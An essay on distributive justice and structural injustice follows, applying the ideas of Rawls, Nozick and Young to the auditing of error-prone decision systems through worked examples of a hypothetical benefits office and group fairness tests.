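# Structural injustice and distributive patterns: how to test decision systems that make mistakes

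## Patterns, procedures and structures: the background

Distributive justice is the branch of political philosophy concerned with how a society should divide benefits and burdens, such as income, housing, medical care and taxes, among its members. Many theories of it amount to a distributive pattern, a rule for how something should be divided among people or groups, such as equally or so that everyone reaches a minimum. Structural injustice usually means injustice that whole categories of people suffer because of how institutions and everyday conduct combine, often without any single wrongdoer. Both subjects bear on decision systems that make mistakes, because a welfare office, a court or software that sorts applications may come very close to the pattern its designers chose while its mistakes still fall mostly on the same people.

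In a hypothetical case, the law grants every low-income household a payment that brings its income up to €1,000 a month. Ten thousand households claim. The benefits office uses a program that compares each claim with tax and address records and flags those that look ineligible, then stops the flagged payments. An audit later finds that the office handled 9,800 claims correctly. In the other 200 cases, 100 households that did not qualify kept receiving money, and 100 that did qualify lost it. Eighty of the households that wrongly lost their money belong to an ethnic minority that makes up a fifth of claimants.

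Before calling this office just, one would have to ask whether the law is right to aim at a guaranteed minimum and whether €1,000 is the right amount. The errors behind the 98 per cent figure also need to be distinguished, since a household that gets somewhat too much money and a household left with nothing to live on each count as one error. It also matters who lost out and why (perhaps the address records are worse for people who move often). An auditor could read every file and still not learn why so many members of the minority need the benefit. Most of the vocabulary for these questions comes from three American philosophers, John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Iris Marion Young, who were writing about whole societies rather than offices like this one.

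### Equality, sufficiency and maximin

A pattern on its own is a rather empty thing. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, a paper on the fairness of automated decisions, describe it as a rule for spreading some X over some set of recipients P, with nothing yet settled about what X is or who belongs to P. Filling in both turns the pattern into a principle of distributive justice. "Equal" is a pattern; "an equal vote for every adult citizen" is a principle. Three patterns matter most here. Write x for the amount a person receives:

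- Equality: x is the same for everyone.
- Sufficiency: x is at least t for everyone, where t is some threshold, such as the cost of basic needs.
- Maximin: of all the distributions that are feasible, choose the one in which the smallest x is as large as possible.

A small table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* helps show how they work. It gives three possible sets of incomes for three people, A, B and C. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

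| | A | B | C | Total | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

D1 comes closest to equality, though none of the three distributions is equal. Maximin also selects D1, but because its poorest member has 9, compared with 8 in D3 and 4 in D2. Someone who cared only about total income would choose D2. Under sufficiency, the choice depends on the threshold. At 8, D1 and D3 both pass and rank equally; at 9, only D1 passes; and at 10, all three fail.

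Suppose a fourth distribution gives each person 5. It is perfectly equal, but all three people are worse off than in D1. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it is one reason why many of them moved to other patterns. Hertweck and colleagues also describe a case in which ten people need five units of food each to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares of four kill everyone, while an unequal division could keep eight people alive. The case is usually used to argue for sufficiency, but sufficiency as defined above is impossible here too, so its defenders have to settle for getting as many people as possible over the threshold. If X is food, maximin also favours equal shares, because four units each is the largest minimum that forty units allow. If X is survival, somebody dies under every division, so maximin ranks them all equally. The choice of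 X can therefore matter as much as the choice of pattern. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that different patterns suit different contexts.

An auditor can tell from the payment records alone whether every household reached €1,000, or whether all households ended up with the same amount. To check maximin, the auditor must also know what else the office could have done with its budget, because maximin requires the worst-off household's amount to be as large as possible.

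Maximin is related to Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) deliberately avoided calling this principle "maximin", because economists already used the word for a rule of choice under great uncertainty and the difference principle is much narrower. It applies primarily to the basic structure of a society, meaning its major institutions taken together. It compares representative people, such as the typical unskilled worker, and measures their prospects by an index of primary goods (rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth). An office that applies maximin to its own claimants therefore uses the same calculation as Rawls but needs its own argument for doing so.

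### Nozick on patterns and history

Applying any of the three patterns in its bare form requires knowing only who ends up with what. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, called such principles end-state or end-result principles and thought this feature was fatal to them. His own theory is historical. A person has a just claim to a holding if she acquired it properly when nobody owned it, received it by a legitimate transfer from someone with a just claim to it, or got it through the repair of an earlier wrong. A distribution of any shape is just if everyone has such a claim to what they hold.

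The encyclopedia's table illustrates this. Suppose that D2 lists the incomes when B holds A as a slave and employs C as overseer, D3 lists them once A is free, and D1 lists them under a halfway arrangement in which B and C still exploit A like a slave for one week in every month. D1 ranked best under both equality and maximin. Hardly anyone would stand by that choice after learning how the incomes came about, which the table alone doesn't reveal.

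Nozick also pointed out that any two distributions with the same profile are equally just under an end-state principle. If I have ten and you have five, and we then swap, the profile doesn't change, so the new distribution is as just as the old one. This also applies to the benefits office, where one hundred eligible households lost their money. If they lost the same amounts, the profile of payments would be identical whether the households came from every part of the city or from one street.

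Besides end-state principles, Nozick described patterned ones, under which shares vary with some natural dimension of people, such as merit, need or usefulness to society. Some patterned principles are also historical. Distribution by moral merit is one, since merit depends on what people did, while distribution by IQ is patterned but not historical. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, therefore warns against treating every patterned principle as a "time-slice" principle, one that judges a distribution at a single moment. The two are easy to confuse because Nozick, partway through the chapter, extended the word "pattern" to cover end-state principles as well. The modern phrase "distributive pattern" follows that broader usage.

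Nozick's best-known argument against patterns concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him twenty-five cents from every ticket. In one season a million people happily pay to watch him, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The original pattern is gone, but the ticket buyers had a right to their quarters and gave them up freely, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick asked where injustice could have entered. If it entered nowhere, the new distribution is just, and a government that wanted the old pattern back would have to keep interfering with what people choose to do.

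Rawls replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that his principle governs the design of institutions and does not call for continually correcting the results. Taxes are public and foreseeable, so Chamberlain never had a claim to the untaxed sum. The encyclopedia entry counters that economies change unpredictably, and that a government which keeps aiming at the best lifetime prospects for the poorest will have to change the rules unpredictably too. Rawls's reply does seem to answer the charge of constant confiscation, but it leaves a smaller dispute about how much instability in the rules citizens must accept. The Chamberlain argument matters less for the invented office, because the office's errors are failures to apply a published rule rather than the result of anybody's free choices among fair options. That changes if one also objects, as Nozick did, to the taxes that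 pay for the office.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

Rawls's account of how a procedure relates to its results fits error-prone systems better than Nozick's does. He distinguished three kinds of procedural justice by whether there is an independent standard for the right result and whether any procedure is sure to reach that result.

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to produce it. Suppose several people want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece. Because this person wants as much cake as possible, they cut equal slices. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

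Pure procedural justice has no independent standard at all. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, then the distribution of cash at the end is fair, whatever it is. The bets must actually take place, though. Almost any distribution *could* have resulted from fair gambling, and that does nothing to justify it. (Nozick made a parallel remark about theft: the victims could have given the thief their goods as presents, but they did not.)

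Imperfect procedural justice is the kind that matters most for decision systems. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, and judges and lawmakers design the rules of evidence to reach that result. No set of rules always succeeds, so a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person or release a guilty one. Legal designers can compare arrangements and keep those most likely to reach the truth, as far as the law's other aims permit.

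The benefits office has the same structure. A household's income and the wording of the statute determine whether it qualifies, whatever the program outputs. The office cannot check this directly because its tax returns are months old, its addresses may be wrong and its staff is limited, so it uses a procedure that gets most cases right. Doctors reading scans for tumours and tax authorities choosing which returns to audit are in the same position. By contrast, a housing agency that draws lots for twenty flats among two hundred equally qualified families is using pure procedural justice. If the draw is run properly, a family that loses is unlucky, but nobody has made an error.

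A deviation is the difference between what a person receives and what the person should receive under the chosen principle. It can be defined only where an independent standard exists, and it has a size and a direction. If a household earns €600 and the office wrongly refuses the €400 it is due, the deviation is a shortfall of €400. If the office wrongly refuses a household with no other income, the shortfall is the full €1,000.

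Rawls wrote that in miscarriages of justice the injustice comes from "no human fault but from a fortuitous combination of circumstances". That is often a fair description of a single verdict, but it is harder to accept for thousands of cases handled in the same way. If wrongful cut-offs in the invented office struck eligible households at random, and eligibility were equally common in both groups, the minority would suffer about 20 of the 100. It suffers 80, so something other than chance is at work. Hertweck and colleagues argue for a separate test of how errors are distributed because such patterns may not be due to chance.

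Rawls hoped to leave people's particular shares to pure procedural justice instead of judging a whole society the way one judges a trial. This would make it unnecessary to follow the changing positions of individuals. But he held that the just procedure this requires exists only against the background of a just constitution and just economic and social institutions. Without that background, following the rules correctly does not make the outcome fair.

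### Young's complaint about distribution

Young thought that philosophers had paid far too little attention to that background. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that theorists with very different politics shared a "distributive paradigm", treating social justice and the proper distribution of benefits and burdens as the same subject. On this model, every question of justice is like the one people face when they divide a stock of goods and compare their portions.

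Young saw two problems with the distributive model of justice. It draws attention to material goods and jobs, and away from the institutions that help determine who gets them. And when philosophers stretch it to cover power, opportunity or self-respect, they describe these as if they were objects that a person can have more or less of, when they are really features of how people relate to one another. Her examples came from American politics. Residents of a rural Massachusetts town organized against a large hazardous waste plant, complaining that state law gave them no option of refusing it. When a major employer in an Ohio city announced that it would close its plant, people there snickered at talk of compensation, because they disputed a private company's right to make such a decision for the whole city. Young thought that clerical workers who spent their days typing numbers at monitored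 speeds would have had the same grievance even on a salary of $30,000.

One could reply that these cases are all still about distribution, of decision-making power in the first two and of decent work in the last. Young anticipated this reply, and her objection to treating relations as things is meant to answer it. Her objection seems stronger for the Ohio plant than for the typists, because a manager could literally redistribute the typists' tedious work. She did not want to abandon distribution, though, and wrote that where people are starving, getting basic goods to them has to come first.

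Young's most famous illustration is the story of Sandy, from *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy is a white single mother with two children. A developer buys her run-down building in the city centre to convert it into condominiums, so she has to leave. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat near work, but the few available are very expensive. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. The landlord, like most landlords there, wants a deposit of three months' rent. Sandy no longer has that much, so she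 faces homelessness.

Nobody in the story breaks the law or treats Sandy badly. She is not to blame either, since she holds a steady job and looks after her children. Young also denied that Sandy's situation was bad luck in the way a lightning strike is. Decent, cheap housing predictably runs short when markets, planning, finance and land-use rules operate normally in such a city and no one invests in non-profit housing on a large scale. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) bases the complaint on what an affluent society owes its members: nobody there should live with such deep housing insecurity while others benefit from the practices that cause it.

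Young used "structure" to mean the way social positions, rules, resources and physical things such as roads and rail lines combine to widen some people's options and narrow those of others. People keep a structure going by acting within it. Sandy considers the suburbs partly because everyone regards them as better places to live. When many people act on that belief, shops and good schools follow them, and some city neighbourhoods lose people and resources. This makes the belief truer, though no one intends that result.

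Sandy's story is awkward for Nozick, who held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. Each step here looks fair enough. He could reply that the starting point was unjust, because past theft and fraud lie behind present property, or that Sandy is unfortunate but has no complaint of justice. The first reply makes her claim depend on the history of land titles, which seems an odd basis for it. The second is consistent, and Young did not refute it. She acknowledged that some people would dispute her judgment of the case, and said that she had no room in the lecture to defend her distinction between social causes and sheer bad luck, on which much of her argument depends.

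### A wide and a narrow sense of structural injustice

Young (2011) wrote that structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes let others dominate or enjoy a wide range of opportunities. Jonathan Wolff examines this wide sense of structural injustice in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). He welcomes the word "threat" because people can be dangerously exposed before they are harmed, but he is less sure that somebody must always gain from another's deprivation. He also insists that harm from a structure is not automatically an injustice. When millions of shoppers move online, many shops suffer, but it is open to argument whether anyone has wronged them. Something further has to make the harm unjust, such as its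 falling on people who were already badly off.

Critics have also objected that Young separated structures from culprits too sharply, because powerful people sometimes build harmful structures on purpose. Browne and McKeown allow for this by distinguishing three kinds of structural injustice. In pure cases, nobody intends, could foresee or can remedy the injustice. In avoidable cases, powerful agents could remedy it but fail to. In deliberate cases, they maintain it because they profit from it.

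Hertweck and colleagues use "structural injustice" in a much narrower sense, to mean that deviations from the ideal distribution are spread unfairly across groups. They know about the wider meaning but say that they restrict themselves to what one can evaluate from a decision system's data.

Structural injustice can exist in one sense without existing in the other, so evidence about one sense is at best a clue to the other. Imagine that the subsidy programme to which Sandy applied handles every application without mistakes and puts each family in the right place in the queue. The programme never deviates from its own rules, so there is no structural injustice in the narrow sense, but Sandy still waits two years and still has nowhere to live. Conversely, a programme might mishandle surnames with accents and delay payments to one group until an engineer fixes the fault the following week. That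 would be an unfair spread of errors, though it need not belong to any lasting process of domination or deprivation.

### Counting the errors

Measuring the narrow kind starts with a table that compares each decision with the truth. In the invented office, the program looks for ineligible claims, so "positive" means that it flagged a household, not that the household got good news. A false positive is a household it flagged wrongly, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but did not. In a criminal trial, these would be an innocent person the court convicts and a guilty person it acquits.

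| | Truly ineligible | Truly eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, payment stopped | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged, payment continues | 100 (false negatives) | 9,400 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The program makes 100 errors of each type, but the error rates differ widely. The false positive rate is the share of eligible households that the program flags, 100 out of 9,500, or about 1 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of ineligible households that it misses, 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. Of the 500 households it flags, 100 are eligible, so 20 per cent of the flags are wrong.

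A group fairness criterion compares one measure, such as the false positive rate, across social groups. Suppose that 5 per cent of claims are ineligible in both the minority, which has 2,000 claimants, and the majority, which has 8,000. If 80 of the 1,900 eligible minority households lose their payments, the minority's false positive rate is 4.2 per cent. If 20 of the 7,600 eligible majority households lose theirs, the majority's rate is less than 0.3 per cent. An eligible minority household is then sixteen times as likely as an eligible majority household to lose its payment, even though the office decides 98 per cent of all claims correctly.

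That 5 per cent is the base rate, the share of a group that has the property the system is meant to predict. It affects almost every figure one might quote. Because ineligible claims are so rare, an office that flagged nobody would still handle 95 per cent of claims correctly, which makes 98 per cent look less impressive. If the program kept the same false positive and false negative rates in a different population of 10,000 claimants with a base rate of only 1 per cent, it would catch 80 of the 100 ineligible households and wrongly flag about 104 of the 9,900 eligible ones. More than half of its flags would then be mistakes, compared with a fifth before.

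## Why a system that errs can pass a pattern test and still be unjust

The invented benefits office decided 98 per cent of claims correctly, but eligible minority households were sixteen times as likely as eligible majority ones to lose their money. An auditor who knew only the first figure would have no reason to suspect the disparity. The percentage of correct decisions is a crude measure, but Hertweck and colleagues argue that even a good measure of how well outcomes match the law overall is not enough, and that a system that makes mistakes also needs a test of who bears them.

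Hertweck and colleagues developed their argument from a puzzle about fairness in algorithms. Computer scientists had proposed many group fairness criteria, most of which require some rate to be equal across groups, and later writers explained these criteria as mathematical versions of egalitarianism. But egalitarianism, like most theories of distributive justice, is usually about individuals. If justice requires each person to have the same, it is unclear why anyone should compare the average for men with the average for women. Hertweck and colleagues answer that the criteria measured whether a system's departures from some ideal were biased against a group, not how egalitarian a distribution was, although the people who used them rarely said so.

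Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) had already complained in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* that the popular criteria leave out the question of who should get how much. In their example, an employment agency has too few support programmes and predicts who will still be out of work six months after registering. The agency could make its predictions equally reliable for men and women without deciding whether the programmes should go to the jobseekers in the greatest hardship or to those who had contributed most to public welfare.

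### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No real decision system gives everyone exactly what the chosen principle says they should receive.
2. When a system deviates from the principle, the harmful deviations can fall more heavily on one group than on another.
3. A measure of how closely the whole distribution fits the principle does not show whether this has happened.
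4. Whoever evaluates such a system therefore needs two tests: a pattern test, which checks how closely the distribution over individuals matches the principle, and a deviation test, which checks whether harmful deviations fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

Premise 1 is stronger than it has to be. A clerk with twenty claimants might well get every payment right, but the conclusion still holds for any system that does make mistakes, which surely includes most large ones. Premise 2 is only a claim that something is possible, and the benefits office is an example of it. The argument depends mostly on premise 3.

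The list also leaves out the moral premise that an uneven burden of errors is unjust and not just unfortunate. Hertweck and colleagues discuss it only briefly, calling systematic discrimination against a category of people "clearly unjust" and pointing to Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Somebody who cares only about individuals could reply that leaving thirty people without money is equally bad whichever group they belong to.

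If every individual receives exactly what the principle requires, the authors infer that no further tests are necessary. In their narrow sense of structural injustice this is true by definition, since without deviations there is nothing to spread unfairly. Their flow chart for evaluators is suitably modest here. The box for perfect fulfilment says only that the distribution follows the chosen pattern, which is less than saying that it is just. (The pattern may have been the wrong one, for example.)

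The order of the tests matters, because what counts as a deviation depends on the principle. A household with €950 a month is €50 short if the guaranteed minimum is €1,000, but not short if the minimum is €900. An auditor who compares error rates before settling on a principle has no firm definition of an error. In an earlier version of the paper, Hertweck and colleagues guess that philosophers had so little to say about deviations because most theories describe an ideal and treat putting it into practice as a technical matter.

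### A thousand claimants

Suppose an office owes €1,000 to each of 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. It pays 970 of them in full and pays the other 30 nothing. In case one, 27 of the 30 are in group A and three in group B. In case two, all 30 are in group B.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A wrongly left with nothing | 27 of 900 (3%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |
| Share of group B wrongly left with nothing | 3 of 100 (3%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
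| Share of all claimants paid in full | 97% | 97% |
| Average payment, all claimants | €970 | €970 |
| Gini coefficient of payments | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The Gini coefficient is the best-known measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It equals the average gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average amount. Here, if we draw two claimants at random (allowing the same person to come up twice), the chance that one has €1,000 and the other nothing is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 5.82 per cent, so the average gap is €58.20. Dividing this by twice the average of €970 gives 0.03. The calculation doesn't use anyone's group, so the result is the same in both cases.

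An auditor who had decided in advance to accept any coefficient below 0.05 would approve both offices. Yet someone in group B with a valid claim has a 3 per cent risk of getting nothing from one office and a 30 per cent risk from the other. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for case two. If 30 errors fell at random among the 1,000 claimants, the chance that all of them would fall in group B is far below one in a billion billion billion.

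This partly answers the person who cares only about individuals. The total harm is equal in the two cases if losing €1,000 is equally bad for everybody. But in case two, the members of group B who did get their money also have a complaint, because the office exposed them to a much greater risk than people in group A with the same claim. The paper is not entirely clear on whether that exposure is itself an injustice or only a reason to suspect one.

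### Why a better inequality measure does not help

Several other measures, like the Gini coefficient, are the same in both cases. The variance of the payments is 29,100 (a standard deviation of about €171), the smallest payment is zero, and 97 per cent of people reach €1,000.

These measures all agree because they are anonymous, meaning that they depend on the list of amounts and not on who has which amount. In *Economic Inequality*, a textbook chapter, the economist Debraj Ray imagines trading incomes with someone called Rajiv. Ray may be unhappy about the trade, but he could hardly argue that inequality had increased.

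Twenty-seven such trades turn case one into case two. Each of the 27 people in group A who got nothing trades payments with someone in group B who got €1,000. Group A then has no unpaid members, and group B has 30, up from three. Each trade leaves the value of every possible anonymous measure unchanged, so all 27 together do too.

Moving from equality to a guaranteed minimum does not avoid the problem. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* lists the same property, which it calls symmetry, among the basic properties of poverty measures. Comparing each payment with what that person is due, instead of with other people's payments, does not distinguish the two cases either. Kuppler and colleagues describe theories of desert as holding that justice means minimising the difference between what people deserve and what they have, but these differences add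 up to €30,000 in both cases. When people are due different amounts, swapping their payments can change the total, but swapping their whole files, with both entitlement and payment, leaves it the same.

Nozick also made his complaint about identical profiles against welfare economics, which usually ranks distributions the same way regardless of who gets which share.

Economists had a respectable reason for wanting the property, though. Subramanian (2004) points out in *Social Groups and Economic Poverty* that it echoes the rule in many liberal constitutions that nobody may suffer discrimination on the ground of birth, race, caste, religion or sex. A measure that gave extra weight to one person's income because of their caste would look suspicious. Subramanian objects that the property suits a homogeneous population, and that economists kept using it out of habit for populations divided into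 groups.

Subramanian shows the conflict with a small example. The poverty line is 50. The poor members of group 1 have incomes of 10 and 20, and those of group 2 have 30 and 40. Each group also has two members with 60, who are not poor. If the person with 20 and the person with 30 swap incomes, group 1 has 10 and 30 and group 2 has 20 and 40. Anyone who thinks poverty is worse when one group bears most of it will say that the situation has improved. But the poor incomes are still 10, 20, 30 and 40, so an anonymous index does not change. He uses this to prove that no poverty index can be anonymous, fall whenever a poor person's income rises, and fall whenever a redistribution among the poor brings the poverty of two groups closer together.

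His result supports premise 3, but it also suggests a gap in the step to the conclusion. One could give up anonymity and build a single index that counts the gap between groups as part of the total, as Subramanian proposes for poverty. That index would distinguish case one from case two without a second test. The argument therefore establishes only that an evaluator needs information about groups, not that this information needs a separate test.

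A middle course is to keep an anonymous index and split it into parts. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) adopted anonymity as an axiom for measuring how unfair an algorithm is, and showed how to divide the total into inequality between groups and inequality within them. One version of their index is half the variance divided by the square of the average, which is 0.0155 in both cases here. The between-group part is the same index, recalculated as if every person had received their group's average payment. In case one everybody would receive €970, so the between-group part is zero. In case two 900 people would receive €1,000 and 100 people €700, so it is 0.0043, about 28 per cent of the total.

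The remaining 72 per cent is inequality inside group B, between the 70 members who got their money and the 30 who didn't. Most of the inequality therefore counts as "within-group", which seems odd in so lopsided a case and illustrates why a single total is hard to interpret. Another reason to keep the results apart is that an index combining overall fit with the gap between groups must give each a weight. Hertweck and colleagues regard the balance between the two as a moral question, and an evaluator who sees only the combined number may never find out how somebody else answered it.

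### A biased marker and a fair coin

A single test is not enough, because passing one does not guarantee passing the other. Hertweck and colleagues give two examples to show this.

In the first example, a teacher marks the exams of students who all deserve a B. Every student in group 1 gets a B, but the teacher is biased against group 2 and gives all its members a C. If group 2 is small, the few Cs look like stray results and barely affect the variance. Suppose five of 100 students are in group 2, and a B is worth three points and a C two. The standard deviation is then about a fifth of a grade, which a school might easily accept as ordinary inconsistency in marking, even though the group averages differ by a full grade.

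The example depends on group 2 being small. With 50 students in each group, the standard deviation would rise to half a grade and the school would be more likely to notice a problem. A pattern test therefore gives large groups some indirect protection, because a system that treats half the population badly also fits the principle badly. The test gives almost no protection to a group that makes up one or two per cent of the population.

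The second example is a bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin. Among applicants who could all repay, half get a loan and half don't, which is as much variation as a yes-or-no decision allows, so the clerk fails the pattern test badly. But group membership doesn't affect the toss, so the groups' approval rates will be close and the clerk passes the deviation test. An office could produce the same combination with the thousand claimants if it equalised the error rates in case two by also refusing 270 people in group A. Both groups would then have an error rate of 30 per cent, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.3.

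The earlier version of the paper adds to the coin example the condition that both groups must include plenty of applicants. This matters because if only ten members of a group apply, there is a 17 per cent chance that three or fewer of them get loans. An auditor would then see an approval rate of 30 per cent or less from an unbiased procedure. With a thousand applicants, the rate will nearly always be within about three percentage points of 50 per cent.

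Hertweck and colleagues mention in a footnote to that version that the teacher could have given everybody a D. The marking would still pass the equality test, which only checks whether the grades are alike, and the test comparing group averages, even though every student deserved a B. The principle "equal grades for equally good work" doesn't specify which grade the work should get. If the principle is instead that students should receive the grade they deserve, each D is a deviation of two grades, and the marking fails the pattern test. An evaluator therefore has to measure deviations from what people are due, which the pattern of equality alone does not specify.

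### Is the deviation test another pattern test?

The deviation test in these examples checks whether average grades, approval rates or error rates are equal between groups. That equality is itself a distributive pattern. Hertweck and colleagues say that both tests require a view about how something should be spread. The pattern test concerns benefits and harms, and the deviation test concerns departures from their ideal distribution. The deviation test usually requires equality across groups, but Hertweck and colleagues allow other standards, such as a limit on the harm that any group suffers.

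This approach differs from the older one in more than wording, because the two can disagree when the principle is maximin or sufficiency. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), which the same three authors wrote with Joachim Baumann, defined group fairness as the just distribution of utility among groups according to some pattern. That definition applies equality, maximin or sufficiency to groups instead of individuals and does not consider deviations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still presents the three patterns this way. For equality, the two approaches often give the same verdict. In case two, everyone is due the same amount, so comparing average payments (€1,000 and €700) leads to the same verdict as comparing average shortfalls (zero and €300).

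The objection's more troubling consequence is that the deviation test does not answer Nozick's complaint that one cannot judge a distribution without knowing how it came about. Like distribution by IQ, the test needs only a table of holdings with a label above each column, in this case a group instead of an IQ score. The group labels are enough to tell case one from case two, which no anonymous measure can do, but they do not show an auditor how people came to have their holdings.

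It is unclear how much the authors want the test to establish. They define structural injustice as an unfair distribution of deviations, which suggests that a large enough gap between groups is itself the injustice. Elsewhere they write that a gap "hints at" possible structural injustice and speak of checking for "signs" of it. The coin example only makes sense on this weaker reading. The authors say they know for sure that it involves no structural injustice because the coin takes no account of groups, and they conclude this without looking at how the tosses turn out. If ten people from a small group applied and only two got loans, the deviations would be uneven, but the clerk's method would be no more biased than before.

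The weaker reading seems the better one. It treats the deviation test as a screen for results that an unbiased process would be unlikely to produce, so the test can go wrong in both directions. If a flood destroys the records of one district, where most of the residents belong to group B, and 30 of them lose their payments before the office can restore the files, the result looks exactly like case two. Or the office's program might reject three people in group B because it treats foreign surnames as a sign of fraud, while a faulty scanner happens to lose the forms of 27 people in group A. That result looks exactly like case one, so it passes, even though the three people in group B each lost €1,000 because of their names.

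Telling such cases apart requires a process test, which examines how the system reaches its decisions and what causes its errors. Hertweck and colleagues deliberately leave this out, saying that they sidestep questions of procedural fairness. In the coin example, they concede that tossing a coin is probably the wrong way to grant a loan, but set the point aside to concentrate on outcomes. In the exam example, the reader is told from the start that the teacher is biased. A school that had only the grades would see a gap of one grade and would have to find out why.

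Beigang, in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, draws a different distinction, between the prediction a system makes and the decision somebody bases on it. Predictions can contain systematic errors for a particular group, and decisions can allocate goods unjustly. The deviation test overlooks this distinction at the benefits office. The program may wrongly flag far more minority households than others, but if the staff telephoned every flagged household before stopping any money, many of those errors would never become shortfalls. Payment records alone would not show whether the program had improved or the staff were correcting its errors.

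### Should the principle already include equal chances?

Another objection is that case two passes the pattern test only because the law's principle required too little. If the law had said that every eligible person should receive €1,000 and that eligible people should have the same chance of receiving it whatever their group, case two would violate that principle. On this view, distributive justice needs no addition, because a decent theory of it would already condemn the office.

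The literature offers some support for this. Kuppler and colleagues list equality of opportunity as a separate distributive principle, alongside equality, sufficiency and others. In their formulation, everyone with the same relevant attribute gets an equal opportunity to receive some amount of a resource. For example, all jobseekers who are equally eligible for support would have an equal opportunity to receive it. Rawls's second principle combines fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle and gives priority to opportunity. Hertweck and colleagues take this as a model for using their two tests together. One would discard every distribution that shows signs of structural injustice, then choose from the rest the one that does most for the worst-off. The comparison is a little loose, since Rawls was concerned with access to offices and positions in society, not the error rates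 of a benefits program. But it shows that a theory of justice can contain both elements.

One possible reply is that a richer principle doesn't reduce the number of things to check. An auditor who adopted it would still have to find out how many people received €1,000 and, separately, whether the failures were concentrated in one group. No anonymous measure would show whether they were, however the law was worded. It could also be argued that a clause about equal chances matters only when the system makes mistakes, because if the office pays everyone correctly, each person's chance of payment is 100 per cent. That is a good reason to treat the clause as a rule about deviations.

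The clause also has the advantage of not depending on any particular view of who should get what. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2024) develops it as a separate principle. Loi also co-wrote the two-test argument. The principle starts from whichever view one holds about the features that justify unequal outcomes, such as a household's income. A decision rule is then unfair if people who are alike in those features have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm depending on a morally arbitrary social trait. All thousand claimants are alike in what they are due, but in case two a member of group A has a 100 per cent prospect of payment and a member of group B has a 70 per cent prospect. An egalitarian and a defender of sufficiency could both object to that while still disagreeing about who should get what.

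These replies defend the practical conclusion, but not Hertweck and colleagues' claim that group fairness criteria do not check whether a theory of distributive justice is fulfilled. If a theory includes equal opportunity, some of the criteria do check whether it is fulfilled, at least in part. It is then largely a matter of terminology whether we speak of one principle with two clauses or of a principle plus a test for deviations.

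The word "chance" raises a harder problem, because most programs, unlike a coin, give the same answer every time they process the same file. Suppose the program in case one fails on any surname longer than twenty letters, and such names are equally common in both groups. The error rate is then 3 per cent in each group, but nobody faced a 3 per cent risk, because thirty people were certain to lose their money and 970 were certain to get it. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that the losers of a lottery have good enough reason to accept the result only if they had equal chances beforehand and the result could easily have gone the other way. For the thirty people with long names it could not have, so equal error rates give them no reason to accept what happened.

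## How to test the pattern, then the deviations from it

Equal error rates may give the thirty people with long surnames no good reason to accept what happened, but an auditor still has to find out whether the rates are equal. That takes several decisions before any arithmetic. The order below follows Hertweck and colleagues, except that the second step comes from *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*:

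1. Choose the principle: what the system hands out, to whom, and in what pattern.
2. Decide which people have an equal claim under that principle.
3. Choose a measure of how closely the distribution fits the pattern, decide how much misfit to tolerate, and run the pattern test.
4. Define a deviation, and decide which deviations are harmful.
5. Compare the harmful deviations across groups. This comparison needs its own measure and tolerance.

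### Benefits and claims

Deciding what a system distributes is hard because the same decision can be good for one person and bad for another. So the 2022 framework gives a yes-or-no decision four possible values for the person affected, depending on the decision and on whether the person has the property that the system predicts. A loan might be worth +1 to an applicant who would repay it and −1 to one who would default, while a refusal might be worth 0 to both. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of applicants in each of two groups. All the approved applicants in the first group repay, but half of those in the second default. The approval rates are equal, but the average benefit is 0.6 in the first group and zero in the second. Binns (2017) had already complained in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that most work in the field assumes that everybody values an outcome equally.

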